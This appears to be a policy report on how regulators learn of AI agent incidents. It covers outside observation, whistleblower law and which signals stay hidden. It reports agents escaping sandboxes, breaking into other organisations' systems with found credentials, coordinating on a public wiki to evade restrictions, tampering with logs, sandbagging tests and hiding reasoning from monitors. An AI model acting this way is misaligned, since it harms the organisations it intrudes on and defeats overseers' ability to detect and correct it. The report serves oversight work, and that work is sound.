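Once an agent acts on someone else's system, the developer no longer has the only record. The system's owner may have logs, and if the system is a public website, anyone can look at what the agent left there. Outside observation therefore depends less on the developer's cooperation than any other channel does. But the people who hold the evidence seldom know that it came from an AI developer's test.

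### Traces outside the company

An intrusion leaves connections, logins and sometimes new files in the victim's records, but someone has to notice that they are unusual. Hugging Face caught the July break-in itself. Services Australia, which runs the public health insurance scheme Medicare, apparently did not notice that an OpenAI agent had got into its statistics portal in June until OpenAI wrote to it in September. Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026) points out that the portal gives out health statistics through an interface that anyone can use anonymously. The agent's requests came through that interface, as a journalist's would.

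Break-ins that use leaked credentials are even harder to spot. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that in two of the three break-ins by Google's Gemini, the model logged in with credentials it had found in a public repository. When a login uses a valid password, the service's operator has little reason to suspect it. The account's owner might notice unfamiliar activity, but only if they check the account.

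Public posts and files are the best evidence for outsiders because anyone can copy them and many sites keep old versions for years. Both cases that independent researchers uncovered in September began with such material.

Customers see an agent's behaviour when it deletes their files or buys something they did not ask for. But each customer sees only their own sessions, so the developer can tell whether thousands of others have had the same experience and the customer can't. OpenAI has AI models search past ChatGPT conversations, where users' settings allow it, for exchanges in which the user's mood worsened, and then check whether the model's behaviour might have caused the change. It found that these conversations were roughly twice as likely to contain the kind of problem it was looking for. No regulator or outside researcher has the data to run that search.

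### The German wiki

DseWiki, a German-language wiki for software developers, had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. On 11 May 2026, OpenAI's agents first tried to edit a group of German wikis that included it, and they succeeded on 24 May, according to the technology site tbreak. OpenAI had allowed these agents to use the web but did not intend them to write on it. It had not allowed web use for the agents that later attacked Hugging Face.

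Activity rose sharply in June. Agents addressed one another, pooled answers to the tasks OpenAI had set them, and shared ways to get around their restrictions and hide what they were doing. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports that agents using 3,700 self-chosen names posted a total of 18,000 messages. Other accounts put the message total at 15,000 or 17,000, perhaps because they count edits and posts differently.

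The wiki's moderators were the first outsiders to react. They began deleting pages in June, and one agent responded by posting a workaround on a backup page for the others to find. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, also reports that the agents abruptly stopped after visitors with links to known OpenAI addresses came to the site. The researchers who later studied the wiki infer that OpenAI employees had discovered the agents and shut them down.

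Those researchers, Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen, published their report on 4 September with a group called the Nightingale Collective. Reuters broke the story the same day. OpenAI confirmed the episode on 5 September and acknowledged that it had not disclosed it publicly, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). By then 104 days had passed since the agents' first successful edit.

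The researchers managed this without OpenAI's help because the circumstances were unusually favourable. The wiki kept its edit history, so they could rebuild pages that moderators had deleted. The site had been almost silent for ten years, so thousands of new posts were unlikely to have come from its regular users. The agents wrote to one another in ordinary language, and roughly half the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI, such as "OpenAIResearcher". The same behaviour might never have been discovered if the site had been busy and discarded old versions of its pages, and the agents had chosen less revealing names.

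Even so, the researchers had the messages but not the agents' instructions or chains of thought. Ars Technica said the agents were probably being tested on their hacking ability, whereas a later report by three of the same researchers says the agents were looking things up on the web. The difference matters to an official because an agent that breaks rules during a hacking test may have misjudged what the test allowed, while one that breaks them while looking up facts has less of an excuse.

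It is also unclear when OpenAI learned of the agents. The Next Web wrote that none of the monitoring in place had caught them and that outside researchers, not OpenAI, found them. That account is hard to reconcile with the visits to the site. If the researchers' inference is right and the activity ended in June, as tbreak's dates suggest, somebody at OpenAI knew before the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI's statement in September did not address what it had known or when. The answer matters because a company that missed the agents needs better monitoring, while one that found and stopped them needs a rule about whom to tell.

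### "Misalignment", not a breach

OpenAI classified the wiki episode as misalignment, similar to cases it had already disclosed, and argued that the industry had no standard for reporting such events. The argument has some merit, since a security team would not normally announce that a program had posted on an open wiki.

One weakness in the comparison with earlier disclosures is that the message boards OpenAI described in August were on its own server, while this one belonged to somebody else, whose volunteers had to clean up after the agents. A company that labels an event a security breach usually asks who owns the affected system and whether to notify them, but the label "misalignment" does not prompt it to ask. In July, OpenAI's staff had made the opposite mistake at Artifactory, treating misbehaving agents as a security fault and restarting the tests.

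After the Hugging Face incident, Representatives Pat Ryan and Greg Casar wrote to OpenAI to ask whether it knew of similar cases. Ryan said the company refused to answer. Individual members of Congress can't compel a company to answer their letters.

Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reported that volunteers kept finding new sites where agents had gathered. Fortune (2026) put the number of additional websites at twelve by 9 September. Byrd told Fortune that the new findings pointed to activity before and after the period covered in the original report. On 16 September, OpenAI published a framework for reporting misalignment, with several more previously undisclosed cases.

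### Was it a model, and whose?

The attack on RubyGems, a public registry of software packages for the Ruby programming language, shows how hard it is for a victim to identify the attacker. On 11 May, somebody uploaded hundreds of malicious packages. Maciej Mensfeld of the registry's security team announced a "major malicious attack" the next day, and the maintainers suspended new sign-ups for about four days, according to Slashdot's *Malicious OpenAI Agents Linked to RubyGems Campaign* (2026). Although the registry disclosed the attack so quickly, it took four months for anyone to name OpenAI in public.

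(Ruby packages also feature in the Hugging Face affair, where agents used some against OpenAI's own Artifactory server. That was a separate event, and RubyGems was not its target.)

On 11 September, Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx (2026) attributed the May attack to OpenAI's agents in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*. Their only evidence was the packages themselves and conversations with the people who run the affected services.

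It is hard to tell whether an AI agent was behind the attack. The code in the packages looked as if a language model had written it, but many human attackers now use models to write their code. The speed and volume suggest automation, but human attackers have long used automated tools. Hugging Face did work out that agents had attacked it, but it had detailed logs from its own servers and experience with AI.

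Many of the RubyGems packages had "oai" in their name, author field or email address, which suggested that the agents were OpenAI's, but anyone could have typed that, including someone who wanted to embarrass the company. Willison (2026), in a post also titled *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, found the agents' similarity to those on the wiki more convincing. Both fetched the same sort of files with similar tricks, and OpenAI had already admitted that the wiki agents were its own. The best evidence about RubyGems therefore depended on OpenAI's admission about the wiki, and it did not exist in May, when the maintainers were dealing with the attack.

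Victims are least able to tell who was directing the agent, which is the question that matters most for loss of control. Even if RubyGems had identified an OpenAI model in May, the obvious guess would have been that a paying customer had told it to attack. Only the instructions and transcripts can show that nobody did, and whoever ran the agent keeps those records. When a developer hires another firm to run a test, as Google did, the evidence may point the victim to the testing firm or a cloud provider instead of the developer.

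The researchers and OpenAI still disagree about what the RubyGems agents were doing. Kitts and colleagues believe the agents tried to steal users' keys (codes that let software act on a person's account) through a previously unreported flaw, but don't know whether the attempt succeeded. *OpenAI Investigates Report Linking AI Agents to RubyGems Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) says OpenAI was still investigating in mid-September. The company later confirmed that its agents had used the registry but said that, as far as it could establish, they had used it only for harmless tasks. OpenAI has the transcripts that could settle the disagreement, but the researchers have never seen them.

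RubyGems repaired the flaw on 22 July, after someone else found it independently. If Kitts and colleagues are right, agents had found it ten weeks before the repair. Willison sees two bad possibilities: OpenAI could not find the attack in its own logs after two similar incidents, or it found the attack and chose not to tell the victim.

This is also why a regulator can miss a public signal. Mensfeld's announcement was public on 12 May, two months before the break-in at Hugging Face, but it described what looked like an ordinary attack on a software registry, so an AI regulator had no reason to read it.

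### Five cases compared

The table gives the dates for the five cases. "Unclear" means that the published accounts do not settle the point.

| Case (2026) | Who noticed first | When the developer knew | Victim told | A government told | Public told | Still disputed or unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German wiki, May–June | The wiki's moderators, in June | Possibly June; OpenAI gave no date | Unclear | European Commission, on an undisclosed date | 4 September, by researchers and Reuters | When OpenAI knew; whether it filed a formal EU report |
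| RubyGems, 11 May | RubyGems' security team, by 12 May | Unclear | Not by OpenAI before 11 September, according to the researchers | AI Office aware by 18 September; no formal report by then | Attack on 12 May; link to OpenAI on 11 September | Whether agents tried to steal keys, and whether they succeeded |
| Medicare portal, 18 June | OpenAI, in a review of old runs | By 12 August | 10 September | 10 September, since the victim was a government agency | 24 September, by the prime minister | What the agent wrote to the server |
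| Gemini and three companies, May | Unclear; the testing firm alerted Google | Late July | Google says it made sure they knew; date unclear | Unclear | 18 September, by *The Wall Street Journal* | Whether Google should have told the public sooner |
| Claude and three organisations | Anthropic, in a search of its transcripts | By 30 July | Unclear | European Commission, before the public | 30 July, by Anthropic | Why the models carried on |

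In the two cases on public sites, people outside the developer noticed first. In at least two of the other three, the developer noticed first, through its own review. No published account shows that any of the seven affected organisations identified on its own which developer's model was responsible.

The Medicare case is the best documented, because a minister released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages on 23 November at a senator's request. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) follows them hour by hour. On 18 June, or early on 19 June in Australia, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards was researching medical spending. It tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian health body, then turned to the Medicare portal. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after the Hugging Face incident prompted a review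 of old test and training runs.

OpenAI's email reached Services Australia at 2.42 am on 10 September, 84 days after the breach by the prime minister's count. It went to an inbox for security tip-offs from the public, which staff checked once a day, so nobody read it for almost 36 hours. The agency confirmed the flaw on 15 September and told the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cybersecurity agency, the same day. The news reached the prime minister's office and the country's AI Safety Institute nine days after the email. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) reports that Services Australia first contacted OpenAI for details on 22 September, although the email had offered a briefing.

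OpenAI is responsible for most of this delay, including the 29 days between documenting the breach and sending the email. But the government then took two weeks to tell the public. The messages show that officials worried OpenAI might announce the breach before the government was ready. An earlier notice would have gone to the same inbox, so it would have helped less than it should have.

Neither side has found evidence that the agent saw personal records, but the delay left the portal exposed. Its flaw was still there when Services Australia checked in mid-September, so for almost three months anyone else could have found it too. The portal's owner was unaware of the flaw during the last month of that period, when OpenAI already knew about it.

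*Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) reported that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public in a speech at the United Nations, along with the possibility that three other government systems were affected. Albanese said that the agent had also written files to an internal server. OpenAI did not mention this in its public account at the time, but it had acknowledged in its private email that the agent created "a small test file". The released documents therefore narrow the dispute considerably and show that a victim may get a fuller account than the public does.

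### One fault, different disclosures

The Gemini break-ins can be compared more directly with Anthropic's, because Google and Anthropic both had incidents with the same outside testing firm, Irregular. In Google's case, Irregular ran a hacking exercise against a fictional company that shared its name with a real one, and left internet access open by mistake. According to The Straits Times' *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026), Irregular told all the affected developers in late July. Anthropic published its account on 30 July, after OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. According to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026), Google decided that its incidents did not require public disclosure, and waited until *The Wall Street Journal* reported the story on 18 September.

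Google had a reasonable argument for not publishing sooner. It says that Gemini stopped each time it realised it had reached a real company. Kerns (2026), in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*, reports that the model took no information and attributes the episode to human error. Gemini behaved better than Claude Mythos 5 did when it had evidence that its target was real, but that is also a reason to publish. An official trying to learn which models stop and which carry on needs both kinds of case, and for seven weeks would have had only cases of models carrying on.

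Blame for the tests is also unsettled. A source told Sabin that the developers and Irregular had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards, so they had different expectations about internet access. In such an arrangement, each party can assume that the other is watching. After its own incidents, Anthropic paused training in late July and built a tool that blocks apparent escape attempts as they happen, according to the International Bar Association's *Artificial intelligence*.

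The dates on which the public learned of these events are a poor guide to when they happened. The wiki, RubyGems, Medicare and Gemini incidents all happened in May and June, but the public learned of OpenAI's role in the first three and Google's in the fourth within three weeks in September. One disclosure led companies to search their records and researchers to search the web, and those searches produced further disclosures. Someone who counted announcements by month would have mistaken the results of these searches for a sudden crisis in September.

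### The Loss of Control Observatory

The same problem affects the Loss of Control Observatory, the most ambitious attempt to count AI misbehaviour from outside. It collects reports that users post on the social network X about AI systems acting against their wishes. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, runs it with funding from the UK AI Security Institute and began monitoring in November 2025. The Observatory logged more than 300 cases in July 2026, almost double June's total, according to The News International's *AI 'loss of control' cases nearly double in a month* (2026).

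The cases include systems that bypassed rules requiring a person's confirmation, and one that copied its user's writing style so it could approve its own work. An agent called OpenClaw pushed a stranger off a gym's waiting list to get its user into a morning class. The user had not asked it to and did not know. No law would require anyone to report this, and the gym would probably have seen only an ordinary booking change. The Observatory is valuable because it picks up events in everyday use that no other channel would.

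The count is a much weaker measure of how often such things happen. It includes an event only if a user notices it, recognises it as misbehaviour, uses X and decides to post. Users don't notice successful deception. Companies that use agents have reasons to keep embarrassing failures private, and people who write about AI on X probably use coding agents far more than the average customer does. These biases make the count too low. Jokes, exaggeration and users who misread their own instructions inflate it. A screenshot also does not show what happened earlier in a session.

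These biases would matter little for the trend if they stayed constant, but they may not have in July, when OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed break-ins. The disclosures gave people a new reason to see a disobedient agent as part of a larger story and to post about it. Agent use may also have grown. Suppose that it rose by 40% between June and July, and that a user who saw misbehaviour became 40% more likely to post. Reports would then rise by 96%, close to what the Observatory found, even if agents misbehaved no more often per task. These figures are invented, but neither change would be surprising.

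Duplicates can also inflate a count. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs an incident monitor with AI-generated summaries, and it has at least three entries for the German wiki takeover. One entry, *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* (2026), dates the takeover to spring 2024. A second, *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection* (2026), gives May 2023 as the start. A third, *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* (2026), combines it with the attack on Hugging Face. A tally of the entries by year would count this one takeover as incidents in three different years, two of them before the agents existed.

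The rise in July may still be real. More capable agents with wider permissions have more opportunities to do harm, and Tommy Shaffer-Shane of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience is right that such events are no longer confined to laboratories. To tell whether agents are behaving worse, an official would need to know how many tasks they did each month, which only the developers know. In the meantime, individual posts are more useful than the total, because an official can ask the developer for the transcript behind any post.

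## What employees can report

Anyone can study the files left by an attack on a public registry, but outsiders can't see an alert inside a company. When OpenAI's on-call staff let a hacking test continue after an alert in June, only people at OpenAI could have told an official. Staff are also the most likely source of information about an edited log, a switched-off monitor or a rise in boundary-probing during training. If managers keep such a signal inside the company, or never hear of it, a regulator will probably learn of it only from an employee.

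There may be many of these signals. Mills reported in September that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were looking into tens of thousands of security incidents (*Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents*, 2026). Most of the incidents may be trivial, but outsiders cannot check because the companies have publicly described only a small fraction of them.

Employees who speak up can lose a lot. In 2024, the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

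By early October 2026, OpenAI had fired members of its safety staff. In *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, Nolan (2026) took the firings to show that, for now, AI companies alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. That claim fits signals that never left the company, but it goes too far for incidents on public sites, since outside researchers exposed the takeover of the German wiki. In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch (2026) argued that the firings expose the risks of self-policing. Koch is also an advocate, as the founder of the AI Whistleblower Initiative, which supports insiders who want to speak out.

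### Who has protection in California

California already protected any employee who reports a suspected violation of the law to a government agency or to a superior. SB 53 added protection for reporting some dangers even when no law has been broken, but only for "covered employees", those responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents".

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the statute. A covered employee may disclose information to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem. The employee needs "reasonable cause to believe" one of two things:

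- the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety, resulting from a catastrophic risk;
- the developer has broken SB 53's own rules on transparency and reporting.

The threshold for a catastrophic risk, as for incident reports, is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident. The employee does not have to wait for the harm or prove that it would have happened.

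Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for covered employees. They must give anyone who uses the channel monthly updates on the investigation, and share the disclosures with their officers and directors every quarter, except for any officer or director accused in the disclosure.

If an employee sues over retaliation, the law makes the case easier to win. The employee must show that the disclosure probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action without the disclosure. This high standard matters because employers can usually offer another reason. Sayidali and colleagues describe a safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said the firing was unrelated to her objection and accused her of sexual discrimination,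 which she denies.

### What the Institute for Law and AI found missing

The Institute for Law and AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* calls the protections a partial success. It praises the wider range of things that staff can report, but questions whether everyone who might see a danger is protected and whether a report will lead to action.

Nobody yet knows how many people are "covered". The term could include only the part of a safety team that deals with catastrophic risks, or it could include most staff whose work touches on safety, even information security staff, because they help prevent the theft of model weights. A court may eventually have to decide, and until then some employees can't be sure whether they are covered. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) traces the narrow eligibility to late amendments. "Illusion" is too strong,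 though, because employees who are not covered can still report violations of SB 53 under the older law.

Contractors generally have neither protection, although AI companies often use them to test models. Outside evaluators also have no protection, whether they make a report or help with a government investigation. This gap matters more now that Anthropic and OpenAI have let evaluators work inside their companies. An evaluator who told the attorney general about an ignored alert could lose access to the company and have no claim under SB 53. Even evaluators who work inside the company are not on the list of people to whom an employee may safely disclose such a danger.

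LawAI also objects to the threshold. Under the statute's wording, an employee who foresaw 49 deaths would not have a catastrophic risk to report. Harm from several smaller accidents cannot be added together, because it must come from a single incident. Employees can rarely estimate such figures for a new technology, so LawAI expects the requirement to discourage them from reporting.

Even a protected report may achieve little. The attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when a company has broken no law, and no federal authority has established jurisdiction over these risks. The state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, or 0.002% of the revenue threshold for a large developer. A lawsuit by the employee could cost the company much more.

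Outsiders will find it hard to tell whether anyone uses these protections. The reports are exempt from public-records requests, and the attorney general's yearly summary, which starts on 1 January 2027, will be anonymised.

### The European route

Europeans can report directly to the AI Office through a secure channel that opened at the end of November 2025, according to *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026). People with a professional connection to a provider, including contractors and shareholders, can submit documents anonymously. Officials can send them follow-up questions through the same channel, according to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. The ability to ask questions is an advantage over a one-off tip because officials seldom know at the start which records they need.

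The AI Office promises to say within 14 working days whether it can handle a case, and to give feedback within three months, or six in exceptional cases. An employee who sent a report on the day of OpenAI's June alert might not have heard whether the office could handle it until mid-July, after the agents had broken into Hugging Face.

Since 2 August 2026, the EU's Whistleblowing Directive has also protected people who report violations of the AI Act. In a guide on the Future of Life Institute's AI Act website, Koivula and Koch explain that the directive covers employees, contractors, suppliers, job applicants and former staff, as well as colleagues and relatives at risk of retaliation. Whistleblowers must have reasonable cause to believe that their information is true and reveals a violation, but an investigation does not have to prove them right. They may go to the authorities without first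 reporting inside the company. The directive also protects going to the press in some circumstances, for example when the authorities have not responded properly within three months or the public faces imminent danger. California's law does not expressly protect public disclosure.

The European route protects employees only if their relationship with the company falls under EU law. An engineer in San Francisco with a Californian contract can report through the AI Office's tool but cannot rely on the directive if fired for doing so. California's protection for reports of danger would not help either, because SB 53 does not list the AI Office as a recipient.

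The other limit is that the directive protects only reports of violations. Koivula and Koch note that it is unclear whether a risk arising solely from internal deployment would violate the Act. They also expected national laws to take time to catch up, and thought reports to national authorities would probably have the strongest protection.

### Proposals in Congress

No federal law protects private-sector AI employees who report a danger that breaks no law. Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect anyone who reports a "substantial and specific" danger to national security or to people's health or safety. Federal law has used that test for government employees for decades, and Sayidali and colleagues write that courts have not read it as requiring a catastrophe. The bill would therefore cover many more warnings than SB 53 does.

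Under the bill, an employee could complain to the Department of Labor and go to federal court if the department did not act. Remedies would include reinstatement and double back pay, and companies could not use contracts to make staff waive these rights. The bill was introduced in May 2025, but *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* on congress.wiki showed no progress by April 2026. *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Senator Chuck Grassley's office, lists 22 groups that urged the responsible Senate committee to support the bill.

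In June, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the yearly defence bill, this time including contractors. Sayidali and colleagues thought the amendment was the proposal's best chance of a vote. In late August, they were still urging Congress to improve the amendment and a separate draft, the Great American AI Act. Any proposal that Congress does not pass before its new members take their seats in January will have to be reintroduced.

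Federal legislation could also suspend SB 53's protections for employees. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House proposal that would override state AI laws for three years. If the final wording covers SB 53's protections, employees would need the federal replacement to take effect at the same time to stay protected.

### An engineer and an ignored alert

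Suppose an engineer at a large Californian developer sees that a hacking test is still running an hour after a monitor reported agents scanning the company's internal network. Nobody has been harmed. Whether the engineer is protected depends on what they report.

| What the engineer reports | Who has protection | What the engineer must reasonably believe |
|---|---|---|
| The test is dangerous | Covered employees only | It poses a specific and substantial danger, resulting from a catastrophic risk |
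| The company broke its own safety framework | Any employee | The published framework required staff to stop the test or tell somebody, and they did not |
| The company failed to report a critical safety incident | Any employee | The event qualifies, and the deadline has passed without a report |
| The company misled the public | Any employee | It made a materially false statement about how it manages catastrophic risk |
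| The decision to continue was unwise | Nobody, under SB 53 | – |

The first report is the most natural one to make and among the hardest to protect. An engineer who runs safety tests is probably a covered employee, but one who maintains the network and happens to see the alert may not be. The engineer must also have good reason to think that a network scan could lead to a disaster. It would help to know that the model is good at hacking and that the agents have left their sandbox and can reach the internet. But even an engineer who had foreseen exactly what happened at Hugging Face would have needed good reason to fear something much worse, because nobody is known to have been hurt and no published account puts the damage anywhere near $1 billion.

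A breach of the company's own framework is a better basis for a report. SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, so breaking one is a violation that any employee may report, whatever the likely number of deaths. The protection therefore depends on what the framework says. If it requires staff to pause a test when an agent leaves its sandbox, the engineer has a strong case, but if it says only that the company will "respond appropriately" to alerts, the company can argue that it did. A pause rule that the company announced elsewhere, as OpenAI did in August, would not count unless the framework included it, though the engineer might argue that the announcement was misleading.

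The engineer would struggle to show that the company had failed to report an incident. Because no harm has occurred yet, the only type of incident that could apply is the one that involves deceiving the developer, and the company would normally have 15 days to report it. These filings are confidential, so the engineer might not know whether the company had made one. LawAI points out that this gives companies a reason to tell their staff when they have filed a report.

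An engineer who only thinks the decision was reckless has no protection under SB 53, even for telling a manager. Covered employees can use the internal channel if they believe in good faith that they have found a catastrophic danger. But SB 53 protects them from retaliation only if they have reasonable cause for that belief, so an employee could use the channel properly, lose their anonymity and have no claim under SB 53. New York's general whistleblower law is broader and, according to LawAI, covers a danger of significant harm to even one person.

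An engineer with a European contract would have an easier task. Koivula and Koch give the example of an employee who reports that a provider's cybersecurity is inadequate, which would violate Article 55 of the AI Act. The engineer could make a similar report about a test that continues while agents scan the network, without having to show a minimum amount of harm. However, the Act may not cover a model that has not been released. Lawyers disagree about this, so the engineer could plausibly argue that it was reasonable to believe the Act applied.

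Grassley's bill would also cover the engineer more easily, because a danger that hacking agents will break into other companies is arguably substantial and specific, even if the break-ins could never cost $1 billion.

### What staff told Axios

Some employees have taken their worries to the press instead. On 24 November, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported that many staff at the two companies no longer believe their strongest internal models can be safely released. The report drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates, who said these models were far more powerful than the public ones and had been difficult or even impossible to contain or control in internal tests.

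Some staff think the problem can be fixed, while others want the companies to stop training new models. Staff are also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Several employees said that executives no longer understood how serious the risks were.

An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements, which could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", that the company might slow down or hold back even at a cost, and that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security. These answers are mostly about what the companies will do next and don't establish whether the models escaped control in tests.

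The most useful claim for a regulator, which Mills attributes to sources, is that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning entirely or write a "cover story" for the people monitoring them. This goes further than OpenAI's published findings that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was often short and occasionally incomplete. If the sources are right, the internal models are harder to monitor than any the companies have publicly documented. A regulator could ask both companies for the tests behind this claim and a list of the models that showed the behaviour.

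The report gives no dates, test records or model names for the failures of control, so it does not establish that any particular incident took place. "Many" employees could be a large share of the safety staff or a small share of the company, and people worried enough to talk to a reporter are unlikely to be typical. Two dozen sources are also weaker evidence if most heard about the same few tests from colleagues. The report does not make clear whether the sources meant tests designed to make a model escape or tests in which it escaped while doing ordinary work, which would be much more alarming.

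Public warnings can still influence politics. In September, a researcher who had just quit Anthropic said that people building AI "earnestly believe it could kill us all" (Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman, 2026, *‘Gambling with our lives’*). LaCasse relays a report that an Anthropic researcher's resignation largely motivated a bipartisan safety bill that three senators were negotiating (*Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*).

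An investigator needs specifics, such as the date of a test, the alert it set off and the name of whoever let the test continue. The people who spoke to Axios may know these details, but the regulator does not know who those people are. In California, they would be safer giving the details to the attorney general than to a reporter, if what they saw meets one of SB 53's criteria.

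## Scoring each signal: visible, late, voluntary or hidden

An employee who talks to an official can make almost any signal visible, but no regulator can plan on that happening. Under the rules in force in December 2026, a signal can have one of four outcomes:

- Early: a regulator would probably learn of it before it led to serious harm or became public.
- Late: a regulator would learn of it only after harm or public exposure.
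- Voluntary: a regulator would learn of it only if the company chose to tell.
- Hidden: a regulator would probably never learn of it.

The table rates 13 versions of the eight signals described earlier, because a signal's rating often depends more on where an agent acts, and whether anyone catches it, than on what it does. A question mark means the evidence could support a different rating. The ratings reflect what the best-placed regulator, usually the AI Office, would see. Most officials would see less.

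| Signal | Mandatory report | Published document | Outside evaluation | Outside observation | Employee disclosure | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A released model resists shutdown in a test | No | Often | Yes | Yes, by researchers | Possible | Early |
| An agent gains access to its model's own weights | EU, within 5 days | Company's choice | If in scope | No | Possible | Early? |
| An agent enters another organisation's systems | EU, if the harm is serious | Often, but afterwards | If the evaluator ran the test | If the victim notices | Possible | Late |
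| Agents exchange messages on a public site | Only if serious harm follows | Company's choice | Unlikely | Yes | Possible | Late |
| An agent deceives a user | Only if serious harm follows | Company's choice | In tests | If the user notices | Possible | Late |
| An agent leaves its sandbox but not the company's network | Rarely | Company's choice | If in scope | No | Possible | Voluntary |
| Agents exchange messages on the company's own servers | Rarely | Company's choice | If in scope | No | Possible | Voluntary |
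| An agent tampers with logs or deceives its developer, and staff find out | California, if catastrophic risk rises | Company's choice | If in scope | No | Possible | Voluntary |
| An agent collects credentials or keeps access after its task | Rarely | Company's choice | If in scope | Rarely | Possible | Voluntary? |
| An internal model resists correction during real work | Rarely | Company's choice | If in scope | No | Possible | Voluntary? |
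| An agent tampers with logs or deceives its developer, and nobody finds out | No | No | Unlikely | No | No | Hidden |
| A model hides its ability in tests | No | Unlikely | Unlikely | No | Unlikely | Hidden |
| Boundary-probing becomes more frequent during training | No | Only if the company measures it | Unlikely | No | Possible | Hidden? |

### Why so few signals arrive early

Researchers can test whether a released model resists shutdown without the developer's help, as Palisade did with o3, so a regulator can learn about this behavior early. The result describes only how the model behaves in a test.

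When a model gains access to its own weights, a company that signed the EU's Code of Practice has five days to report it, so the AI Office could learn of it before any harm occurs. The rating has a question mark because the AI Act may not cover an unreleased model and a company could argue that access alone had harmed nobody.

Break-ins at other organisations often come out eventually, but how soon depends heavily on the victim. Hugging Face noticed its intruders within days, while the agency that runs Australia's Medicare apparently knew nothing until OpenAI wrote to it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) calls Hugging Face a "unique target" because it is an AI company that uses AI to defend itself, and says the full list of affected organisations is still unclear. If the victim had been less alert, the same attack might have stayed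 secret until OpenAI chose to disclose it.

Messages on a public site also count as a late signal. Outsiders can read them immediately, but the German wiki's moderators did not know whose agents they were deleting, and the public learned months later.

Users who catch an agent lying often post the evidence. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), in *Scheming in the wild*, searched the social network X for posts with screenshots or shared chats, and found 698 separate incidents between October 2025 and March 2026 that suggested scheming or related behaviour. In the most serious, a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used software library, rejected an agent's proposed change, and the agent then published a blog post shaming him. The maintainer wrote about it himself, so anyone could learn of it, but only after the agent had attacked him.

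### Signals that depend on the company

Disclosure of most signals inside a company is voluntary because the thresholds in reporting laws are much higher. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told a state hearing on 10 August that even the Hugging Face break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. If an attack by 700 agents on another company does not require a report, California is unlikely to get one about an agent that reached only the next server before staff stopped it.

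Companies sometimes volunteer such cases. OpenAI disclosed that a long-running internal model had spent about an hour finding a flaw in its sandbox so it could submit its work publicly on GitHub. Its instructions were to post results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service. The submission was public, but only someone who knew the instructions could have recognized it as a violation.

Outsiders cannot find messages on a company's own servers. OpenAI records that its agents were also coordinating on a second package server by 17 June, which only OpenAI could have discovered. Tampering that staff detect can also stay hidden from outsiders. California's law might require a report, but the company decides whether the tampering showed a materially higher catastrophic risk.

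Two of the voluntary ratings are less certain. The first covers agents that use someone else's credentials, whose logins look normal to the service. OpenAI said its agents had compromised credentials on four platforms besides Hugging Face, The Decoder reported. Such a case could come out late if a break-in follows and the victim traces it, or never if the developer misses it too. The second rating covers internal models that resist correction during real work. Most of the public evidence about resistance comes from tests, so this rating relies mainly on the lack of outside witnesses.

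The new embedded evaluators could bring some of these signals out sooner, although nothing guarantees that a regulator hears what they find.

### Signals that nobody may see

Successful tampering is hidden almost by definition, so its absence from METR's catalogue of incidents is weak evidence that it hasn't happened. A model that hides an ability leaves even less to find, because a deliberately low score looks like a genuine one. When instructed to underperform, GPT-6 Astra could do so without alerting monitors built to catch it.

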